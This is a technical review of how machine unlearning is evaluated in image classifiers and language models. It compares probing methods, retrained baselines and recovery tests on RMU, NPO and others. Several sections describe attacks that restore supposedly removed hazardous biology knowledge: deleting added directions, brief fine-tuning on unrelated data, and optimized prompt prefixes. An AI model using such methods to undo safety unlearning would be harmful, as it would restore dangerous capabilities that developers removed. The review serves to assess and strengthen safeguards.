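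The explanation is a pattern called neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's last hidden states cluster tightly around their class mean, and the output weights for each class line up with that mean (measured from the average of all class means). Gao and colleagues found that unlearning preserves this alignment for the retained classes and breaks it for the forgotten one. They also prove that if the class means stay fixed, the best solution for a common form of gradient ascent points the forgotten class's weights in the opposite direction to its mean. For example, if the mean is (3, 4), reversing the weights from (3, 4) to (−3, −4) changes its score from 25 to −25. An edit that rotates hidden states creates the same mismatch by moving the states instead of the weights.

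A follow-up experiment tested this by repeating the unlearning with every layer frozen except the output layer. Training on random labels again reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. Accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, compared with 92.9% when the whole network was trained. The hidden states were identical to the original network's, so a model can pass the usual output tests even though its hidden states have lost nothing.

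A probe trained on labelled images of the forgotten class might have learned the class from those images. To avoid this, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, fit a linear map from the unlearned network's hidden states back to the original network's, using only images outside the forget set, and then apply the original output layer. Across 14 unlearning methods, this restored accuracy on the forget set to within 5–15% of the original. They conclude that these methods apply an invertible linear distortion, a category that includes rotations. The map can't have learned the forgotten labels, but the original output layer was trained on them. The result shows that the hidden states still distinguish the class, which might also be true of a network that never trained on it.

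### What a model that never saw the data reveals

Gao and colleagues and *Erased, but Not Gone* both trained networks from scratch without the unwanted class, then trained a probe on labelled images of every class, including the missing one. The table shows how often the probe recognised the missing or forgotten class on CIFAR-10. SCRUB, which appears in both studies, trains a copy of the network so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them elsewhere.

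| Network | Gao and colleagues | *Erased, but Not Gone* |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 46.0% |
| Highest after unlearning to near-zero output accuracy | 92.6% | 83.4% |

A network trained without airplane images still learns about edges, skies and metal surfaces from the other classes. The probe can then learn from its own training images which combination of these features indicates an airplane. On CIFAR-100, probes recognised missing classes more often in the retrained networks (85.2%) than in the originals (75.0%), although those averages cover only five of the hundred classes and vary a lot. High probe accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that a network retains anything from training on the forgotten data.

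*Erased, but Not Gone* concludes from its 45% accuracy that the class is no longer linearly separable after retraining. This is too strong, since guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Retraining reduced the separability in both studies but did not remove it, and the results differ only in how much remained.

Several differences in set-up could explain the gap between 77% and 45%:

- Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten choices of missing class, while the other study's figure is for airplanes. Accuracy in Gao's retrained networks had a standard deviation of only 4.6 points across classes, so the choice of class is unlikely to account for 32 points.
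- The networks in *Erased, but Not Gone* started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, while Gao's started from random ones. Extra pretraining should make an unseen class easier to read, which is the opposite of what happened.
- The probe in *Erased, but Not Gone* trained for only ten passes through the data at a low learning rate. A class that the network never learned to separate may need a longer search, so this seems the likeliest cause.

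Neither study varied these factors one at a time. SCRUB's raw accuracy differed by almost 30 points between the two studies, but it was within three points of the retrained network's in both.

This is why a retrained model is the right baseline. It has the same design and remaining data as the unlearned model, and its probe gets the same training, so any accuracy above its level must come from the forgotten data or from the unlearning itself. In Gao's experiment, random labels left probe accuracy about 15 points above the retrained model's, a much smaller gap than the one above guessing. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, the gap between the most readable unlearned network and the retrained model was 38 points.

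A model can match the baseline on one probe and still differ from it. *Erased, but Not Gone* also compared hidden states with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the similarities between inputs in one network match those in another. Two networks whose hidden states differ only by a rotation score 1. On the forget set, ten retrained networks mostly scored between 0.78 and 0.84 against one another, while SCRUB averaged only 0.52 against them. So its hidden states differ from theirs by more than a rotation and by more than the usual variation between training runs. But CKA doesn't identify what differs, so the difference might have nothing to do with the forgotten class.

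### Baselines for language models

Retraining a large language model for every test is impractical. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) use small models and unusually careful controls. Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, can recite texts such as the MIT software licence. Rupa and Andy paired each memorized text with a paraphrase the model can't recite and trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds apart. They tested the probe on a pair left out of its training, so recognising particular texts wouldn't help.

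Memorized texts might differ from paraphrases in wording or style, so Rupa and Andy subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorized. Averaged over layers, the difference was 0.32 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. A network of the same design with random weights gave 0.19, so more than half of the average effect required no training. The later layers give better evidence. At the fourth of six layers, the trained model's difference reached 0.64, while the random network's peaked at 0.33 in the first layer and fell below zero by the last.

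They also tested a network that had memorized nine texts and was small enough that they could train a clean baseline for comparison. This second network saw the same openings with constantly changing continuations, so it had nothing fixed to memorize. They then trained the first network to imitate the second. The first network's probability of reciting a memorized text fell from 0.98 to about 0.00003, but the probe's accuracy at its best layer was still 0.92, compared with 0.66 for the clean network. This gap suggests that a trace of memorization survived.

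That trace is a sign that the model has memorized a text, but the model hardly relies on it to produce the text. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction at the fourth layer of Pythia-70M, the difference there dropped from 0.64 to 0.16, yet the model kept reciting the memorized texts, and their log-probability fell by at most 0.12 nats per token.

### Comparing hidden states before and after

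Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, also probe for a yes-or-no property, namely whether a text belongs to the forget set. On TOFU and MUSE, linear probes could still tell after all the major unlearning methods they tried. To measure what unlearning had changed, they divided the information about this label Y between the original model's hidden state B and the unlearned model's hidden state U:

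I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information

They call the part found only in B unlearned knowledge and the shared part residual knowledge. If B contains 0.9 bits about the label, U contains 0.6 and the two share 0.5, then unlearning has removed 0.4 bits, left 0.5 and introduced 0.1. More residual knowledge was associated with greater vulnerability to known attacks that reconstruct forgotten text, which suggests that the measure captures something that matters in practice.

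The researchers estimate the shared part by training one linear probe on each model's last hidden layer and pushing the two probes to make the same predictions. The result is a lower bound, so a high value shows that information remains. Goel and colleagues suggest that a value near zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning, but it can't, because information could remain that these two probes didn't detect.

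"Residual" also covers more than leftover knowledge. If the forget set differs in subject from the other texts, a probe will be able to read the label from both models, and from a retrained one too. The edit itself can also make the label readable. LUNAR adds a vector to hidden states in the forget set, and RMU trains them towards a fixed vector. A probe could detect either change even if everything else about the text were gone. If the label was already readable from the original model through the subject, the decomposition would count this new signal as shared. A retrained model would help with the difference in subject, and probing for the content of the texts rather than their membership would help with the signal from the edit.

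### Training a model to defeat its probes

One way to keep unlearning from changing only the output weights is to tie those weights to the hidden states. Gao and colleagues did this by resetting each class's output weights to that class's current mean hidden state at every pass through the data, so that training had to change the hidden states. The results depended heavily on which unlearning method they combined this with. With UNSIR, probe accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 31%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 92%. With random labels, the network still recognised the forgotten class 81% of the time in its ordinary output.

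Probe accuracy on this network is 31%, far below the 77% for a network retrained without the class. Gao and colleagues count the lower accuracy as an advantage, but it means the network has also lost general visual features that it would have had without ever seeing the class. That may be acceptable for removing hazardous knowledge, which is a different goal from undoing the influence of some training data.

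Jung and colleagues train the network to shrink the hidden state of every forgotten image towards the zero vector. Of the methods they compared, only this one withstood the linear map back to the original network. If the shrinking were complete, it would delete all differences between the forgotten images, much as RMU's target would. It could also make a forgotten *class* easy to recognise, because only its images would have hidden states near zero.

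For language models, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), which minimizes

forget loss + α × retain loss − β × average loss of the best probes.

The forget loss comes from NPO. The best probes most accurately reproduce the forget set from the model's current hidden states at four chosen layers. Because of the minus sign, the training loss is lower when even these probes fail. On each benchmark, this added about two hours of training and used 15–50% more memory. The table compares PARS on MUSE-News with NPO and with SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning. Higher scores mean more leakage, except in the last row.

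| Score on MUSE-News | Original | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with forgotten articles | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Keywords in answers about them | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
| Keywords, allowing 64 sampled answers | 96.4 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Overlap after brief relearning | – | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| Keywords after brief relearning | – | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Keywords in answers about retained articles | 55.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

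In ordinary use, PARS is no better than the other methods. It does better when someone tries to recover the removed knowledge, especially in the overlap after relearning, which is 35% lower than SAM's. The paper's text reports reductions of 61% for overlap and 19% for keywords, but its table gives 35% and 10%. A lot still leaks, since 64 attempts at an answer usually turn up the right keywords.

Reisizadeh and colleagues describe PARS's forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but its score for correct answers was 13.0, compared with 18.6 for NPO and 26.7 for the original model. With 64 samples, PARS scored 73.7 and the original model 84.3. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses about facts such as an author's birthplace, and finding out how many would require testing a model that was never trained on those authors. Reisizadeh and colleagues did not test PARS on WMDP, so its effect on hazardous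 knowledge is unknown.

### When a probe does worse than guessing

Training that rewards a probe's failure can go too far, because predictions that are reliably wrong are informative. Suppose a yes-or-no label is equally often yes and no, and a probe with accuracy a errs equally often on both. Its predictions then carry

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

bits of information about the label. This is 0 for an accuracy of 50% and about 0.53 for both 90% and 10%. An accuracy of 0% gives the full bit, since reversing each prediction makes it correct. With four equally likely options, a probe that is always wrong still rules out one of them, which is worth at least 0.42 bits.

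PARS has some protection against this. A probe retrained until it is optimal can always ignore the hidden state and make a constant guess, so the model can't push the probe's loss above that of such a guess. The model's own output has no such limit. One standard test scores the probability a model assigns to the forgotten texts, relative to the alternatives at each token. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better. But a model never trained on these texts would probably not score them that low, so someone with a list of candidate texts might identify the forgotten ones by their extreme scores.

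If a probe scores below chance, the first thing to check is whether the researchers trained it on the edited model. An edit that only reverses the sign of every hidden state can lower the accuracy of a probe trained before the edit from 100% to 0%.

A fresh probe can also score below chance. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M so that each memorized text and its paraphrase would have the same component along the current probe's direction, refitting the probe every 25 steps. The model became much less likely to recite the texts, by 3.25 nats per token, and a new probe at the last layer misclassified every held-out text. Rupa and Andy conclude that the edit had reversed the signal and that flipping the probe's predictions recovers it completely. They recommend reporting the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is higher.

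They are right to warn against reading 0% as erasure, but reversal doesn't fully explain the result, because a new probe would learn a reversed direction as readily as the old one. The 0% could also come from testing the probe on each pair after training it on the others. Suppose that for three pairs, the memorized text's component exceeds its paraphrase's by 1, 1 and −2, which average to zero. A probe trained on the first two pairs learns that memorized texts have the higher component, and gets the third pair wrong. A probe trained on the first and third learns the opposite, because their average is −0.5, and gets the second pair wrong. Training on the second and third fails in the same way, so every prediction is wrong even though no single rule separates memorized texts from paraphrases.

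An edit that evens out these differences could produce such a balance. Flipping the probe's predictions would then work on the texts used in the edit but fail on new ones, so the probe needs to be tested on memorized texts that the edit didn't use.

Other kinds of probe detected information that the edit had missed. The edit had changed only the hidden state of the last token, and a linear probe on the average over all tokens still scored 0.91–0.96 in the middle layers. After Rupa and Andy extended the edit to these averages, that probe dropped to about 0.55, but the best nonlinear one still scored 0.79, and the score at the last layer returned to 0.93. They had only seven texts, so high scores could more easily arise by chance. When they shuffled the labels, allowed flipping and took the best of five layers, a linear probe on the last token reached 0.93 about one time in 20.

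## How easily can the capability be brought back?

A probe is separate from the model, so its success doesn't show that the model itself could use the information again. Researchers usually test that by fine-tuning the model to see whether it relearns the capability, and how to interpret the result depends on what the fine-tuning data contained.

### What makes a recovery test fair

Some tests retrain the model on the forget set. *BLADE* (2026) does this for one pass and finds that it weakens unlearning by both its own method and a rival one. But a model that had never seen the forget set would also learn something from that pass, so the test can't distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge gained in the retraining.

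Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would be if the true answer were 1949. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

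I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

This only makes sense for facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model either, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another. The year in which Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, for example, is no help in guessing when Pac-Man came out.
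2. Split them at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V.

Suppose a model is trained on some of the unlearned facts (T) and tested on others (V). The facts in T don't reveal those in V, so if accuracy on V rises well above guessing, the answers must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Training on T can recover them because the unlearning treated both groups alike, so whatever reverses it for T tends to reverse it for V.

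Independent facts are hard to find. WMDP contains groups of questions that follow one template, as well as near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep. Deeb and Roger filtered the biology and cybersecurity questions so strictly that only 785 of 3,260 remained, although most of the discarded ones were probably harmless.

### Knowledge from pretraining mostly comes back

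The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped by subject, and the filtered WMDP. In each test, T had 628 facts and V had 157. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain loss, and training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that accuracy on material to keep fell by at most 5%. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining, so that the test would cover the facts and not one wording of them.

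They measured the result as a recovery rate:

(accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training).

The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on all three sets. The rate doesn't subtract guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so the score above guessing would fall from 35 points to 27.8. That is 79% of the original, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

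Applying RMU more strongly didn't stop the model from regaining high accuracy on the dates, even at a strength that cut its accuracy on retained material to 25%.

### Facts inserted by fine-tuning are different

For a fourth set, Deeb and Roger invented names, gave each a random year of birth, and taught them to the model by fine-tuning. Here the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on incorrect answers, though it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after the same training on T. This is the control that the design needs, and it leaves little room for hidden knowledge in the two models that failed to recover. (The 31.2% is the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, which probably explains why it is above 25%.)

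The first version of the paper reported that these birthdays could be recovered too. A reviewer then asked about repeated names, and some names did appear several times with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger corrected the data, most of the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, in a way that further training can easily reverse. If so, experiments on invented facts make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining. TOFU and PISTOL may have the same problem, because models also learn their invented authors and contracts by fine-tuning, but results from one set of birthdays aren't enough to establish that.

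A failed recovery is informative only if the test can find facts that are still hidden in the model. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the first half still contained everything it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and training on T quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore detect birthdays at least when they are hidden in this way.

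The method could still miss facts if each one were hidden separately, for instance in a different layer, because unlocking T would not help unlock V. Deeb and Roger also acknowledge that the method doesn't cover skills. Nobody can divide the ability to write code into two parts that reveal nothing about each other, and much of what people call dangerous capability is skill of this kind.

### A few unrelated examples can be enough

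At about the same time, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared unlearning with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse. The experiments used Zephyr-7B, which originally answered 64.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy after each edit and after three attempts to reverse it.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
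|---|---|---|---|
| After the edit | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| One direction deleted at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

Ten general biology texts can't contain the answers to 1,273 specialised questions, so nearly all of RMU's recovery must come from knowledge still in the weights. With 1,000 such texts, all three models recovered fully. The test in the last row extends the 2024 test, which deleted a single added direction from an RMU model, by deleting a different direction at each layer. This restored the whole lost score without changing any weights.

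Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning obscures knowledge much as refusal training does. Of the two unlearning methods, RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training in all three tests, and NPO was harder.

### Six unlearned copies of one model

In 2026, a researcher ran similar tests on six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn hazardous biology with a different method. One used RMU and another used NPO. Two more combined each of these with ILU, an addition meant to make unlearning withstand later fine-tuning. The fifth used GradDiff, which is gradient ascent with a retain loss, and the sixth used IDK-AP, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know.

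To test whether the models still knew the answers but were refusing to give them, the researcher looked for a direction that controlled refusals, and found a clean one only in the model trained with RMU and ILU. Deleting it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. Accuracy on the biology questions didn't improve (the confidence interval excluded gains above 1.4 percentage points), so refusal wasn't what suppressed the knowledge in that model.

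In a second test, the researcher deleted the direction that unlearning had added, as in the 2024 test on Zephyr-7B. In a third, the researcher fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, direction deleted | Biology, after arithmetic training | MMLU before and after arithmetic training |
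|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed gain | 44.3% | 54.7%, 57.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | No confirmed gain | 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |

The researcher also deleted random directions and a matched control direction. Neither brought back much accuracy, and deleting the real direction left MMLU about the same. The gains in the third column therefore depend on which direction is deleted.

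After training on arithmetic problems, which contain no virology, the RMU model regained 92% of its lost score. Its MMLU accuracy fell slightly, so a general improvement can't explain the recovery. The GradDiff result is less clear, because that model's MMLU accuracy rose from chance to 54.7%, which means the training also repaired general damage to the model.

A general repair can raise the biology score even if no hazardous knowledge returns. A model that could answer only the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues found answerable without their text, and guessed on the other 868, would score

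(405 + 868/4) / 1,273 ≈ 49%.

RMU's 69.5% is far above that. After the arithmetic training, NPO is level with it, while IDK-AP and NPO with ILU are below it. Their gains are weak evidence that knowledge of the subject survived.

The researcher also read some of the answers that changed from wrong to right after the direction was removed. The reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of them for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In most of the others, the explanation contradicted the chosen option or made no sense. Some of this comes from the unlearned models rather than the recovery, since only 60–63% of the explanations were sound even on questions that a model had answered correctly all along. The original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of cases.

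These samples were small, but an even smaller check after the arithmetic training showed a similar pattern. In the most extreme case, the NPO model's accuracy rose to 56.4% even though it wrote incoherent text in response to every question. A model's recovered accuracy on a multiple-choice test can therefore be much higher than the share of questions it would answer usefully.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

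*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) sorts unlearned models by whether their forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic. Forgetting is reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores the original score on the forget set, and irreversible if the score stays far below the original. Forgetting is catastrophic if the score on the retain set also collapses. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

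Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, over 100 successive requests. They tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and then trained the model on the same data again. Its original accuracy on that data was 78.9%.

| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Internal change after unlearning | Internal change after relearning |
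|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

All three models seemed to have forgotten most of the material, and only the last failed to recover it. But that model had lost its other knowledge too. Its accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%, so the removal can't be considered successful because it destroyed the model.

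The last two columns show the mean PCA distance. At each layer, Xu and colleagues find the two directions along which the original model's hidden states vary most (the first two principal components). They record how far the average hidden state moves in the plane of these directions, then average over all layers. They also use CKA, as *Erased, but Not Gone* did, and two other measures:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between the directions of greatest variation before and after the edit.

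- Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the output's log-probability with respect to each weight, which shows how sensitive the output is to that weight.

In the table, a large PCA distance accompanies failed recovery, and it can be computed before anyone tries relearning. But it doesn't measure lost information. For example, the states (3, 4) and (−3, 4) have the average (0, 4). Deleting the first coordinate turns both into (0, 4), so the average doesn't move and the PCA distance is zero, even though the only difference between the states is gone. A 90-degree rotation moves the average to (−4, 0), a distance of about 5.7, but loses no information. CKA does better here, since it equals 1 for the rotation and is undefined after the deletion because no differences remain to compare.

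The distances also have no common scale. A Qwen3-14B model with a distance of 40.4 recovered from 48.4% to 77.0%. A Llama-3-8B-Instruct model with a distance of only 1.3 recovered from 20.6% to 43.6%, whereas it recovered to 77–80% after gentler unlearning. Xu and colleagues limit the prediction to a fixed set-up.

#### How much the relearning data matters

Xu and colleagues then varied the data used for relearning on a Yi-6B model that gradient ascent had reduced to 0% on the forget set. The first column gives the amount of data relative to the size of the forget set.

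| Amount of data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated data restored most of this model's accuracy, but a smaller test, with a tenth of the data, would have suggested that the forgetting was permanent. Testing with prompts would also have missed the recovery, because rewording the inputs, adding a jailbreak text or showing the model five examples left accuracy at 0.03% or lower.

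Gradient ascent at similar settings had also wrecked the model's performance on the retain set. So part of the recovery is a return of general ability with scientific prose and code, which a model never trained on these texts would also have. Xu and colleagues consider retraining such a model too expensive, so the experiment doesn't show how large that part is.

Xu and colleagues found one candidate for the outcome that developers want. It combined gradient ascent and a retain loss with WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. The same amount of data, equal to the size of the forget set, had brought the model in the table back to 65.7%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points, which is a lot for damage that is supposed to be limited. Xu and colleagues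 call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and "seemingly" is fair because this test didn't use any of the forget set, 10% of which was enough to restore performance in the main experiments.

### Does the test teach the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, object that recovery tests may put new information into the model. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and tested Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have known any of the answers because it was released before TOFU existed. Training it on 100 to 500 of the questions made it noticeably better at the rest, an improvement that the usual reasoning would count as recovered knowledge.

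The model may have learned the question format or patterns in how the wrong options were written. There are also ten questions per author, so a split that separated an author's questions would leak facts directly.

A second argument concerns prompts. Łucki and colleagues used an automated search to find a 100-token text that, placed before each question, raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions amount to about 1,430, so the text could in principle contain the answers. However, the search used only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. It could have gained more information about the answers only indirectly, through a term in its objective that compared the model's hidden states with those of the original.

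Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on all the biology answers, then used seven questions to search for a prefix on that model. Adding the same prefix to a copy that had not been trained on the answers raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as proof that a prefix can contain answers, but the prefix might also have helped the copy use information it already stored.

Their third objection is that the measured recovery depends on how answers are scored. The RMU model's 53.9% comes from comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. When the model had to write the answer out, the same prefix gave only 26.3%. Fine-tuned NPO models likewise recovered when scored by letter but not when scored by the probability of each answer's full text.

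These objections apply very unevenly to the recovery results:

- *BLADE*'s test and the forget-set columns in Xu and colleagues are fully exposed, since the training data contains the tested material. Some of the relearned models even scored higher than the original, up to 83.8% against 78.9%, so the relearning must have taught them something.
- The retain-set results are partly exposed, because general biology may help with questions about hazardous biology. Ten examples can't help much. Feng and colleagues attribute RMU's 62.4% to five retain-set examples, but Łucki and colleagues list that figure for five from the forget set. The retain-set figure is 61.6%, with ten examples, so the correction makes little difference.
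- Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to avoid the problem, and the control with birthdays shows that it worked there. No such control exists for the other three sets, because every available model has learned those facts in pretraining.
- The arithmetic training can't have taught biology. It is exposed to the objection about scoring, as the unsound explanations confirm.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much information each test could have supplied and check several answer formats. The strongest results for RMU hold up when that information is taken into account, but none of the high recovery figures for hazardous biology has been fully checked across formats.

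### Comparing the families

RMU is the easiest to reverse in most of these comparisons. NPO was harder to reverse in every fine-tuning test by Łucki and colleagues. Among the six Llama models, NPO regained 49% of its lost score after arithmetic training, compared with 92% for RMU. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a tenth of their forget set and measured how much of an answer's opening they needed to reproduce the rest. With ordinary weight updates, RMU's forgotten answers came back sharply and NPO's came back least. A model trained without the forget set scored low throughout the same fine-tuning, so the rebound isn't just new learning. These results fit the finding that RMU largely adds a vector at one layer and leaves the later layers unchanged.

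Low recovery can also mean that the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning test on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. RMU regained 27 percentage points, and a variant of it regained 30. Models whose internal computations had changed a lot even on general text regained little, because they had stopped working in general. NPO may seem durable for the same reason, since the NPO model among the six wrote nonsense.

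How easily a capability returns also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) compared twelve methods and found that their weaknesses differ substantially depending on whether the model is retrained on the forgotten subject or fine-tuned on other material. A ranking of methods from one kind of test may therefore not hold for the other.

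Dang and colleagues come closest to testing deletion against another operation. They trained some models to add a concept vector and others to remove it. Fine-tuning on a few examples that were from the forget set or closely related to it restored the knowledge in both, though the models trained to add the vector were somewhat more resistant. Fine-tuning on irrelevant examples restored nothing, which seems to contradict the arithmetic result for RMU. The amount of data could explain the difference, since unrelated data had almost no effect on Yi-6B until there was a lot of it.

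No published relearning test seems to compare rotation with deletion directly, but the running example gives some idea of what to expect. After the rotation into an empty third coordinate, the state is (0, 4, 3) or (0, 4, −3), and reversing this takes one new weight in the reader, on the third coordinate. The gradient for that weight is proportional to the coordinate's value, 3 or −3, so the first training step moves it the right way. After a deletion built into the weights, W′ has a 0 where W had a 3. The reader still has a weight of 1 on the coordinate this entry produces, and the inputs still differ, so the gradient for the missing entry isn't zero either. Changing one weight can reverse either edit, and there is no obvious reason for the deletion to last longer.

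A projection that stays in place while the model runs, by contrast, blocks the gradient along the deleted direction, so the feature has to reach later weights through another direction. In the example, the third coordinate could carry the feature, but the weight that would write it there and the weight that would read it both start at zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other's value, so the first training step changes neither. A real model has many nonzero weights that could carry the feature, so the projection would slow relearning but not prevent it. Anyone who controls the model can also remove the projection.

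## Which edits survive fine-tuning?

An irreversible operation doesn't necessarily make a removal irreversible. After a deletion built into the weights, nobody can compute the old matrix W from PW, but fine-tuning can learn a replacement from data. Subtracting one matrix from the other gives the missing piece:

W − PW = vvᵀW = vuᵀ, where u = Wᵀv.

This is a column times a row, so it has rank one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, fine-tuning has to find 4,096 numbers rather than almost 17 million. In the running example, u is (3, 0).

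The gradient also points towards a repair of this kind. If L is the training loss, h the hidden state and x the layer's input, the gradient with respect to the edited matrix is (∂L/∂h)xᵀ. Its part along v is

v(vᵀ ∂L/∂h)xᵀ,

again the column v times a row. It is nonzero as long as the loss depends on a later reader that still responds to v. If x still carries the feature, training can reconnect the two. The new row doesn't even have to be accurate. With (1, 0) in place of (3, 0), the layer writes (1, 4) and (−1, 4), which the old reader can still tell apart. Deleting k directions raises the rank of the repair to at most k.

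A developer can try to block this repair by leaving the projection in place while the model runs, so that no new weights can write along v. The developer can also choose an edit that the model can't learn to repair from the attacker's data. Any virology text helps to restore u if v carries something that every virology text uses, but when v matters only for one obscure fact, texts about other facts may contain very little information about the missing row.

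### A projection that stays in place

Metamorphosis Representation Projection (MRP), a method from Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, takes the first approach. It inserts a projection after the feed-forward blocks of a few layers, two by default. For each topic the model should forget, the method works as follows:

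1. Record hidden states for 200 examples from the retain set and 200 from the forget set.
2. Remove from the forget-set states everything that lies in the space spanned by the retain-set states.
3. Find the directions along which the remainder varies most, and make them the rows of a matrix Q. The inserted projection is P = I − QᵀQ.
4. Train Q, and nothing else, with gradient ascent on the forget set and an ordinary loss on the retain set.

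Each new topic adds two directions per layer to Q, and the old ones stay, which helps keep earlier topics forgotten when requests arrive in sequence. When Wu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B forget the biology questions in ScienceQA, its accuracy on them fell from 64.0% to 36.3%, but unlearning chemistry and then physics brought it back up to 44.7%. With MRP, accuracy on the forgotten topics was still about 30% after four requests, close to the 31% expected from guessing.

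In the relearning test, each model unlearned one category of biology questions, "Genes to traits", and was then fine-tuned on two related categories, "Classification" and "Heredity". After five passes through the fine-tuning data, the MRP model scored 38.3% on the unlearned category, while the best of the other methods had risen back to 50.6%. Guessing gives about 35%, so the MRP model was 3.3 points above chance and the next-best method was 15.6 points above. Some of the latter's gain may be new learning, since questions about heredity could easily teach something about genes and traits. Measuring that would require a model that had never learned the category.

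Wu and colleagues attribute this resistance to projections being irreversible. With P in place, changing the preceding weights by ΔW produces the hidden state P(W + ΔW)x, which has no component along the deleted directions for any ΔW. The rank-one repair therefore fails at that point. But MRP never changes W, so removing the inserted projection restores the original model. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether their attacker could retrain or remove the projection, although the result depends on it. The protection is plausible when customers fine-tune a model through a company's interface, because the company controls which parts change, but it offers very little when the model's weights and code are public.

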